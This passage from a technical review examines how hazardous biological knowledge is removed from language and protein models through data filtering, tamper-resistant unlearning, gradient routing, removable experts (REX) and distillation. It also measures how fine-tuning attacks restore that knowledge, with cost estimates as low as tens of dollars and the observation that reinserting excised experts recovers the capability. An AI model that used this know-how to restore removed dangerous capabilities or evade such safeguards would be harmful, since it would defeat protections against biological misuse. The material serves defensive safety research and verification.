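Models protected by both data filtering and circuit breaking failed to answer correctly even when given the abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, wherever the text comes from. The two methods have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to combine them. The combination still failed when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, as did every other defence they tested.

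They also suggest that a provider could make use of this limitation by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users.

Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slipped through the filter or that a search tool supplied. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. But their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, so the experiments can't settle whether this trend reverses in more capable models.

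### Filtering viral proteins

The most complete measurement of what it takes to restore filtered knowledge comes from a study of protein models by Maiwald and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026. The researchers trained models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain. The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion weights, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens.

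Maiwald and colleagues compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained on four filtered versions, or tiers, of the same data. Each tier also leaves out everything removed in the tiers below it in the table.

| Tier | What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
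| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The researchers used two narrower tiers, one for pathogens on official control lists and one for influenza A, only to sort the test sequences. At 3 billion weights, they trained only the unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 models.

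They used three tests. The first was the training task on proteins the models had not seen, scored by cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error in units called nats. In the second, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the score was how well that ranking correlated with laboratory results. The third was contact prediction, which means predicting which distant parts of the chain touch when the protein folds. The table shows how tier 1 filtering changed the first two scores on viral proteins.

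| Weights | Change in prediction error (nats) | Change in mutation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

Filtering had no detectable effect on the mutation results for the three smallest models. In contact prediction, the filtered 3-billion-weight model lost 2.8 percentage points of precision on viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models' prediction error stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models' at every size, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest. Filtering damaged viral tasks more in larger models because larger unfiltered models were better at those tasks. From the smallest model to the largest, mutation correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071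 in the filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both.

These averages combine very different results for different viruses. At 3 billion weights, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in prediction error among families with enough test sequences. On influenza A, tier 1 filtering raised the error of the 650-million-weight model by only 0.008 nats. Filtering can only remove an ability the model would otherwise have had, and ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins even without filtering. A removal claim about a named pathogen therefore needs a test on that pathogen, because a large average effect across all viruses could come almost entirely from others.

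### From exaFLOPs to dollars

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral proteins. Average performance returned to the unfiltered model's level at every model size, on both prediction error and mutation effects. Even tier 0 models recovered, although the fine-tuning data did not include the 1.9 million similar proteins from other organisms that the tier 0 filter had also removed. The researchers tested the models only at intervals, so the computation needed for each recovery is given as a range. The first column of ranges is for the group of viral proteins that took the most computation to recover.

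| Weights | Recovering prediction error (exaFLOPs) | Recovering mutation effects (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million | below 0.04 | below 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | below 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

To turn the highest figure into money, they used the speed of an H100, another data-centre chip, whose theoretical peak is 989 trillion operations a second. Real training reaches only part of that peak, and they assumed 34%. In an hour, one chip then performs

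> 989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations

or 1.21 exaFLOPs. Dividing 14 and 24 exaFLOPs by 1.21 gives about 12 and 20 hours. At $4 an hour, and before rounding, the cost is $47 to $79.

That price covers one successful run and leaves out staff, failed attempts and the work of finding data, though most of the relevant protein data is already public. Restoring filtered knowledge to these models involves almost none of the large expense that protects a filtered language model. The study tested only fine-tuning of all the weights, so cheaper methods may exist.

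Recovery on a benchmark could be superficial, so Maiwald and colleagues also trained the unfiltered, filtered and recovered models, each with 3 billion weights, on laboratory measurements of mutations and tested them on viral proteins held back from that training. The recovered model's correlation was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's was 0.063 lower. Recovery was less even on individual laboratory datasets, where the largest shortfall was 0.136. Recovery also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than the viral performance they regained.

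The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may account for some differences between model sizes. They also stopped training at 150,000 steps, whereas the original ESM-2 trained for 500,000. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing then, so a fully trained filtered model would probably have had more to recover. None of the tests measured whether a model could help someone cause harm.

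### Does recovery get relatively cheaper with scale?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining budget to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for prediction error and noted the disagreement. Much of it may come from how the two studies set that budget. If a model with *N* weights trained on *D*(*N*) tokens and needs *R*(*N*) tokens to recover, the share is

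> *s*(*N*) = *R*(*N*) / *D*(*N*)

Measuring computation instead of tokens gives about the same share, because the number of operations per token cancels out.

Rathi and Radford trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, the amount of text that makes best use of its computation. *D* therefore grew about thirtyfold from their smallest model to their largest, so the share could fall even if *R*, the number of tokens needed for recovery, rose considerably. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so in their study the share rises whenever *R* does.

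When their figures are converted back into tokens, recovery took 0.26 to 0.39 billion tokens at 150 million weights, 0.92 to 1.05 billion at 650 million, and 0.79 to 1.31 billion at 3 billion. The increase from the smallest model to the middle one is clear, but the last two ranges overlap, so we can't tell whether the largest model needed more tokens than the middle one. At both steps, *R* grew more slowly than model size. If the training text had grown in proportion to model size, *R* would have fallen as a share of that text, as it did for Rathi and Radford.

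The two findings are therefore compatible, though they might not agree under equal conditions. More pretraining widened the gap in the protein models, so a larger *D* would probably have raised *R*. The studies also used different kinds of data, English text in one and proteins in the other.

Someone who wants the knowledge back has to pay the total cost, whatever the share. The computation needed rose three- to sixfold as models grew from 650 million to 3 billion weights, roughly in line with model size. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If computation stayed proportional to size, restoring the knowledge in a model of 300 billion weights would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. This extrapolates far from small protein models, but it suggests that the cost of computation alone would stop few organisations.

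### Released models with filtered data

Developers already rely on filtering in biological models whose weights anyone can download. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes so that the open model would not spread the ability to design human viruses. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out sequences unique to viruses and sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins.

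Black and colleagues found that fine-tuning partly restored Evo 2's ability to make predictions about viruses. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also report partial recovery with little compute. They also found that Evo 2's activations carried some useful information about viruses before any fine-tuning. The model had presumably learned this from the sequences of other organisms, so some of what a filter targets doesn't have to be learned afresh. Performance remained modest in both studies. Neither can show what full recovery would take because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

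In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, while the models kept their useful abilities. The removal appears to be partial, and a model that keeps some of an ability has less to relearn.

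### What A.1 and A-Med would learn

Filtering offers good protection for A.1. The WikiText experiment restored none of the filtered knowledge, even though it used more text than the 250 million tokens Jin and colleagues used to imitate standard post-training. The developer would still have to keep pathogen text out of the update, for instance by running the original filter on the new data.

A-Med is harder to protect because legitimate medical fine-tuning data may cover the field that the developer filtered out. A price of $80, or even $80,000, deters only people who would be paying to restore the removed knowledge. The medical company has already collected its text and rented its chips for another purpose, so any pathogen knowledge that A-Med gains costs the company nothing extra.

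Rathi and Radford's experiment is close to this case. They defined medicine to include virology, immunology and the study of disease, and they restored the removed performance with ordinary biomedical articles, which a medical company would naturally choose too. If A's filter was equally broad, building A-Med would in effect repeat their recovery experiment. If the filter was narrower, the outcome depends on the company's corpus. A corpus of 3 billion tokens, a tenth of them about infectious disease, would contain 300 million tokens on that subject. O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack used about as many, though its data more closely matched the hazardous subject.

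Leaving out every document about pathogens might not be enough either. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered 3-billion-weight model only on mutation data from non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins. On a second set of viral proteins, unrelated to any in the training data, it closed 33%. Most of this improvement probably came from general skill at the task, since the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead. But a verdict based on a fixed threshold depends on the whole score, including any part that comes from general skill.

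The developer could require the company to run A's filter on its corpus before training. That would keep out most of the removed material, but it would also take out literature on infectious disease that a medical model needs. Black and colleagues see the same conflict in biological models, where limiting what a model can do with viruses may also hold back vaccine design.

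## Removal designed to survive later training

Training data has to be filtered before pretraining, so filtering can't help a developer whose model is already finished. That developer can try to make unlearning withstand later training, or can distil the unlearned model by training a new model only on its outputs. A 2026 method also makes it possible to locate a capability within a finished model and remove it.

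### Unlearning that resists fine-tuning

Plain unlearning tends to leave knowledge in the weights behind a block that later training can weaken. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty intended to make an unlearned model insensitive to such training. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning or ILU, minimises

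> ℓ_u(*θ*) + λ ‖∇_w ℓ_ft(*w*∘*θ*; *D*)‖², evaluated at *w* = 1

Here ℓ_u is an existing unlearning objective, such as that of RMU or NPO, *D* is an ordinary fine-tuning data set and ℓ_ft is the model's loss on it. The number *w* multiplies the model's outputs, leaving them unchanged at *w* = 1. The gradient measures how much the fine-tuning loss would change if *w* moved slightly away from 1. If it is large, training on *D* is likely to move the weights away from where unlearning left them. The penalty therefore favours weights that training on *D* is less likely to move. Using one number in place of billions of weights is a crude approximation, but it reduces the computation needed.

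With school mathematics problems alone as *D*, the penalty also protected the model against training on five other tasks, such as sorting news articles and judging film reviews. Adding two more data sets did not help further. Using the hazardous text itself as *D* worked less well, probably because the unlearning objective lowers accuracy on that text while the penalty may raise it.

The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, converted from the error rates that Wang and colleagues report. The third column averages accuracy across six unrelated tasks, measured at three points during training on each. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, is a rival technique that searches for weights where small changes barely affect the forget loss.

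| Method | After unlearning | During unrelated fine-tuning | After training on 60 forget-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64% | 63% | not tested |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 46% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | not tested | 40% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% | 50% |

ILU almost entirely prevented unrelated training from restoring the removed knowledge, but training on 60 samples of the removed material still raised the RMU version's score by 14 points. ILU is therefore better suited to A.1 than to a model that someone attacks deliberately.

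Without ILU, RMU lost most of its effect in Wang and colleagues' experiments, whereas Fan and colleagues had found that unrelated training barely affected RMU on a Qwen model. Wang and colleagues used a different model and trained until accuracy on the new task stopped improving, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A verifier can't assume that a method that survives later training on one model will survive it on another.

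To see why ILU helps, Wang and colleagues compared the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning move the weights. For NPO, the cosine between the two directions was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the weight changes made by unlearning. For ILU, it was 0.09, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

Another approach, tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR), simulates attacks during unlearning. It repeatedly fine-tunes copies of the model as an attacker would and adjusts the original to make those attacks fail. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR and ILU were equally resistant to unrelated fine-tuning, but TAR took about five days to train and ILU about two hours.

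Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, keep the simulated attacker and make the updates more selective. They train a copy of the model on the forget set, calculate the unlearning gradient on that copy and apply it to the original. Their hypothesis is that ordinary unlearning makes the circuits that hold the knowledge dormant, after which the gradient can no longer find them. Training the copy would reactivate those circuits and expose them to further unlearning. For each weight, they compare the unlearning gradient *g*_u with the gradient *g*_r that improves performance on the retain set:

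> update = *g*_u if sign(*g*_u) = sign(*g*_r), and 0 otherwise

Sondej and colleagues' method, MUDMAN, uses disruption masking, which drops every change that would harm general performance. It also rescales the gradients, which otherwise shrink late in the process. They report a 40% improvement over TAR, but they compared MUDMAN with a simplified version of TAR, and their largest model had only a billion weights. They also note that they did not run Deeb and Roger's test for knowledge left in the weights.

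Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, did use that test. They began by finding the directions in which a model's activations vary most across the forget set. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. Along the minor directions it reverses much less. A simplified analysis of training gives

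> share reversed along direction *k* ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* σ_k² *T*)

where σ_k² is the variance along the direction, *T* the number of relearning steps and *c* a constant. By this formula, once relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning or MCU, removes the dominant directions from the activations *h* before calculating the unlearning loss:

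> P(*h*) = *h* − Σ_k ⟨*h*, *v*_k⟩ *v*_k

The sum covers the average activation and the leading directions *v*_k, so unlearning acts mostly on the minor directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best combination of methods left biology accuracy at 22.8% after unlearning and 26.4% after relearning, close to chance. It lowered the MMLU score by less than a point.

MCU contributed only a small part of that result. Added alone to the same unlearning loss, it lowered accuracy after relearning from 58.8% to 57.5%. CIR, an earlier technique from Sondej and Yang that removes dominant directions from the gradients instead, lowered it to 29.7%, and adding MCU to CIR lowered it further to 26.4%. The ablation still supports the explanation. Accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning was 37.6% when Xiao and colleagues removed random directions and 31.6% when they removed the same number of dominant ones.

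Other researchers have tried to stop unlearning from merely suppressing answers. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found that common methods mostly strengthen neurons that suppress an answer and leave those that produce it largely intact. Their method penalises any growth in suppression. In a 3-billion-weight Llama model that had unlearned facts about celebrities, retraining on a tenth of the facts raised accuracy on the others to 15% with the penalty and to 48% without it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a similar gain on hazardous biology. After relearning from 60 samples, the model scored 36% with the paper's version of NPO and 63% with plain NPO.

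### Stronger attacks and repeated unlearning

Fine-tuning on sixty samples is a light test. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, though not CIR, with full fine-tuning on hazardous biology text. Some slowed relearning under certain training settings, but none prevented it once the researchers varied the settings. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning therefore needs to state the range of settings tested as well as the amount of data used.

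*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) also found no method that withstood fine-tuning, but it describes a cheap remedy for a developer who still controls the weights. The developer stores the change *δ* that unlearning made and adds it again after each round of fine-tuning:

> *θ*_new = *θ*_fine-tuned + *δ*

Reapplying the same update after further training lowered the biology score even of models trained directly on the forget set. This would work for a developer's own updates, and for customers who fine-tune through the developer's service and never receive the weights. It does nothing about downloaded copies. It also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, since the same update has to suppress it each time.

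### Confining knowledge during pretraining

Deleting weights removes knowledge more definitively than unlearning does, if the developer knows which weights hold that knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to control where knowledge is stored during training. Ordinarily, every training text can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text, so the developer can choose which part of the network learns from each text.

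The chosen part of the model can collect more knowledge than the labels cover. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the model's activations, but that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this absorption, and it explains why localising works better than filtering when some hazardous passages are unlabelled.

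One method removes a capability by adding neurons to certain layers, routing the unwanted text to those neurons during training, and then deleting them. A short round of training on harmless text repairs the damage from the deletion. When the method was used to remove the subject of forests from a small model trained on children's stories, it worked better than filtering the training data if only some of the stories had labels.

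Shilov and colleagues tightened the masking in their method, selective gradient masking or SGTM. The earlier version masked gradients at the activations, which let some hazardous text change weights outside the designated part. SGTM masks the gradients of the weights themselves. For text *x* and a group of weights *θ*_g, the update is

> Δ*θ*_g = −η *m*_g(*x*) ∇*L*(*x*)

where *m*_g(*x*) is 0 for the general weights when *x* is labelled hazardous, and 1 otherwise. To measure how much unlabelled text still leaks into the general weights, they used Spanish as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. After deletion, a model that had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew, although the largest in that experiment had only 64 million weights.

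They also removed biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on biology took 350 steps to restore the lost performance after excision, compared with 50 after RMU, 325 after filtering out biology articles and 350 after also filtering out related subjects. Excision was about as durable as filtering, and the developer could keep articles on medicine and chemistry in the training data. Excision needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. The model was too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the experiment measured only prediction error.

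GRAM, the modular design of Roland and colleagues, applies the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer has a core network *E*₁ and a small module for each sensitive subject, and its output is

> *h*_out = Σ_i *m*_i *E*_i(*h*_in)

The switch *m*_i is 1 if module *i* is present and 0 if the developer has removed it. The core is always on. One training run with four modules (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code) gives 16 possible versions, so the verifier has to specify in a removal verdict which ones they tested.

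Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM closely matched filtering at every size. When only half the training data was labelled, GRAM did better. They measured the ability a model retained on a removed subject as the share of ordinary training that would have produced the same prediction error. That share was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering. Both figures are high because much of the skill needed to predict specialised text is general language skill. The models had only been pretrained, and Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether post-training would reinforce or erode the separation. It is therefore still unknown whether GRAM's removal would survive a developer's own updates.

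### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

In October 2026, Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory published REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), a method for moving knowledge into experts that can be removed from a model. They applied it to three mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 experts in each. For every token, the router scores the experts in a layer and uses the top eight. Moving biology knowledge in this model took 273 million tokens of training, a tiny fraction of the amount used in pretraining.

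**Adding experts.** Jin and colleagues measure how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two rates, so the new experts start with much of the relevant computation. They then scale down the originals, by half in the Qwen biology run, to keep them from competing with the copies for hazardous text. Setting the originals to zero would badly damage general ability.

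**Gradient masking** lets hazardous text change only the new experts and general text change only the original ones. General text can't use the new experts, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts gets no further training and fades. In the Qwen biology run, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so these experts remained close copies and the separation came from changes to the router and the original experts.

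**Steering the router.** Two extra losses send hazardous text to the new experts. If *z* is the average share of routing weight that the new experts receive, the first loss is

> λ_h max(0, 0.75 − *z*) on hazardous text, and λ_s max(0, *z* − 0.02) on general text

It becomes zero when the new experts get at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. An expert with very little weight can still be among the eight that the router picks, so the second loss acts on the ranking for general text:

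> E[ max(0, 0.1 − (*s*₈ − *h*_max)) ]

Here *s*₈ is the eighth-highest score among the original experts and *h*_max is the highest among the new ones. The loss is zero when every new expert scores at least 0.1 below the cut-off. On biology text, the new experts' share of the routing weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76% across the three models.

In **excising**, the developer deletes the new experts and their rows in the router. On Qwen, this lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 81.8% to 62.9%. In another of the models, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts changed the score by less than a point, so it mattered which experts were deleted. But 62.9% is still far above guessing, because some knowledge remained in the original experts and some in parts that REX never moves, such as the attention layers.

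A light round of RMU on the remaining experts lowered the score by 30.5 points, to 32.4%. This was a larger drop than the excision itself produced, but later training is known to undo RMU.

Removal reduced general ability mostly in related subjects. Accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while accuracy on the other subjects fell by less than three points.

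### Excising again at each delivery

The most useful idea in REX for keeping a removal claim valid is to put the deleted experts back into the cleaned model, post-train this full model in the ordinary way, and cut the experts out again before delivery. Jin and colleagues argue that the router keeps sending text related to the hazardous subject to the removable experts, so most of what the model learns from that text leaves with them.

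They tested this with 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP for Qwen3.5.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU, the best baseline | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, public model fine-tuned directly | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, full model fine-tuned, then excised | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, full model with its experts | 80.8% | 81.7% |

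RMU was the best of nine unlearning baselines before fine-tuning. NPO ended slightly lower after fine-tuning, at 76.0%, but only because it had removed little to begin with, which left little for fine-tuning to restore. RMU retained 13% of its original reduction after fine-tuning, while REX retained 80%.

The third row of results is the ablation that isolates repeated excision. It starts from the same public model and uses the same data, but the removable experts are absent during training. The score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly its level between the excision and the clean-up. The same happened on a second model, Intern-S2, where the two scores were 64.6% and 64.3%. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step but not the effect of the excision. The pattern did not hold on the third model, Gemma 4, where the score stayed well below its level before the clean-up.

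Training the full model may protect the clean-up for a simpler reason than the one Jin and colleagues give. With its experts in place, the model already handles biology text well, so training on that text does little to remove the block from the other weights. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

None of the nine baselines in the comparison was designed to survive fine-tuning, so nobody yet knows whether REX beats ILU or TAR. Jin and colleagues also removed the life-science parts of the fine-tuning data and tested only one update. REX's results varied between models, ending at 41.3% on Gemma 4 but 55.0% on Intern-S2. With the 45% threshold used earlier for model A, A.1 would pass if it behaved like Qwen and fail if it behaved like Intern-S2. Even on Qwen, a second update that raised the score by about ten points again would take it over the threshold, unless the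 developer repeated the clean-up.

### Outsiders and the full model

A company that downloads the public version of A to build A-Med has no removable experts to put back or cut out. Its situation matches the ablation, in which the score nearly doubled to 63.0% after training on data without any life science. Training on clinical and biomedical text would probably raise it further. Jin and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge, so their results can't support a claim that the released weights are safe from outsiders.

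The developer could offer to build A-Med in-house by training the full model on the company's corpus and then removing the hazardous experts. But the router might classify much of that corpus as hazardous, and part of what the company paid for would then be removed along with those experts. The drop in performance in the biology and health subjects suggests this is a risk, though no experiment has measured it.

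Repeated excision also requires the developer to keep the full model, which scored 81.7% after the update, close to the original. Deleting the removed experts would be safer, but the next update would then have to start from the public model. Only eight of the 264 experts in each layer are removed, and putting them back into the cleaned model raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8% without any training. Anyone who obtains both parts could therefore recover the capability with almost no effort, so the developer has to track and protect the removed experts as carefully as the full model.

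A provider could also leave the experts in the deployed model and block the router from choosing them. When Jin and colleagues compared this with deleting the experts, the scores on cybersecurity questions agreed within the margin of error. A verifier who only asks questions therefore can't tell whether the experts are gone or could be brought back by changing a single setting. With access to the weights, the verifier can count the experts. Each layer of Qwen3.5 has 256 if the developer deleted the new ones and 264 if they are still there.

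## How successors inherit removed knowledge from earlier models

The developer trains model B from scratch, so the changes it made to A's weights do not protect B. But B is linked to earlier models through distillation, in which a new model (the student) trains on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). B's teachers are A and an older model that still has the pathogen knowledge, and the two could have opposite effects on B.

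### Two forms of distillation

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Write p_T for the teacher's probabilities and p_θ for the student's. In distillation on probabilities, the student minimises

> ℓ_prob(*θ*) = E[ Σ_v p_T(*v* | *y*_<n) log( p_T(*v* | *y*_<n) / p_θ(*v* | *y*_<n) ) ]

where *y*_<n is the text before position *n* and the sum covers every token *v*. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does. The text itself can come from anywhere, including ordinary pretraining data.

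In distillation on generated text, the teacher writes and the student learns to predict what it wrote:

> ℓ_text(*θ*) = E[ −log p_θ(*y*_n | *y*_<n) ], with each *y*_n drawn from p_T

Averaged over everything the teacher might write, ℓ_text equals ℓ_prob plus a constant, so both losses push the student towards the same probabilities, but ℓ_prob gives the student more information per token. If the teacher gives a hazardous word a probability of 3% at some point, the word appears in about one of every 33 texts it generates, and a filter can delete those texts. With ℓ_prob, the student's target includes the 3% every time, even if the word never appears in the text.

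In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that developers increasingly use this method in post-training. Their version swaps p_T and p_θ in the formula, which weights each token by the student's own probability, so facts to which the student assigns very low probability add little to the loss. On-policy distillation may therefore be slow to pass on facts the student lacks, but they tested preferences, not facts.

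### Routes into a successor

A successor inherits removed knowledge most directly when it is distilled from a teacher that still has it. Developers have a reason to choose such a teacher, because the strongest model usually makes the best teacher and removal tends to weaken a model somewhat. With REX, for instance, the developer keeps a full model that is much better at biology than the public one. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) reports that, more generally, a student can gain its teacher's knowledge of domains that the student's own training data lacks. This knowledge is often fragile, and the student may lose it when it is later trained with another teacher.

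Synthetic text is training data written by a model. It states facts in words, so a developer can filter it like any other text. But a model that writes a million biology exercises may mention pathogens in some of them. It may also word a fact differently from the papers the developer used to build the filter, so the filter may miss it.

The developer can unintentionally collect earlier models' outputs from the web. People post chatbot answers online, including answers from other companies' models, and web crawls pick them up. Removing knowledge from A doesn't remove text that older models have already written, so the filter on B's training data must catch that text, as it must for text by human authors.

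A successor can also start from weights that predate the removal. A developer who used unlearning on A probably still has a checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from before that step. Building B on this checkpoint brings back all the removed knowledge, even if B's training data contains no text about pathogens. If the developer filtered A's data from the beginning of pretraining, no such checkpoint exists.

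### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation can also fail to pass knowledge on to the new model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They started with a model of 100 million weights, trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean represented the capability to remove. They also trained a model of the same design on only the English. This "oracle" represents perfect data filtering.

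Lee and colleagues then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. By the end, both behaved almost exactly like the oracle. They then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens, at ten learning rates, and counted the best result for the attacker. The student that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly. The student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle.

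The same thing happened in a model with 300 million weights, where addition and subtraction were the skills to keep and multiplication and division the skills to remove. A verifier who only questioned the two students would have judged them the same, although one still had the removed ability in its weights. This is also the best evidence on successors that start from old weights, since they kept the removed ability even when they learned from a teacher that had none of it.

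A developer who needs unlearning has no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers instead. They unlearned with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens on text from the forget set. In the arithmetic model, MaxEnt lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student of the same size, using the original pretraining data, including the Korean or multiplication text.

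The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some came close to the models trained on perfectly filtered data. In arithmetic, RMU produced the weakest student and had also been the worst teacher, scoring 62% on the skills to keep and 7% on those to remove. *DUET* (2026) likewise found that a teacher badly damaged by gradient ascent passed the damage on to its student, which still did not forget well.

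Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it. This is the approach's main attraction for a developer whose model is already finished. However, it requires another full-length training run, since each student took as many steps as its teacher's original pretraining.

### UNDO and its cost

To reduce that price, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of starting from random weights, and then repair it by distillation. They call the method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The student's starting weights are

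> *θ*_perturbed = (1 − α) *θ*_suppressed + α β *N*

where *θ*_suppressed are the weights after unlearning, *N* is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, and α and β set the amount of damage. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from random weights. In between, some of the old network survives, which makes the repair cheaper but may also preserve some of the hidden knowledge. The noise turned out to matter less than α, and simply shrinking the weights (β = 0) can work too.

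Training continues until the student regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep, or has gone once through the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues then place the result on a scale between unlearning alone and perfect filtering:

> robustness = (*P*_UNDO − *P*_unlearned) / (*P*_filtered − *P*_unlearned)

Each *P* is performance on the removed skill after relearning. A score of 0 means no gain over unlearning, and a score of 1 means the student is as hard to retrain as the filtered model. More damage made the student more robust but took longer to repair. At α = 0.6, repair needed about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in arithmetic. At its strongest, UNDO matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch.

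These percentages compare numbers of training steps and leave out the computation needed to run the teacher. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so a teacher of the same size adds roughly a third. A run with 80% of the steps would then need about 107% of the computation, which saves nothing unless the developer has another reason to distil. Many developers already distil large models into small ones that are cheaper to serve, and for them an unlearning step beforehand adds little computation.

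In a discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the UNDO results underwhelming because even 50% robustness took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. They had hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1%. A co-author replied that developers may have faster ways to distil than an academic team, and the commenter conceded that a low-compute UNDO run could be a useful trial before a full distillation.

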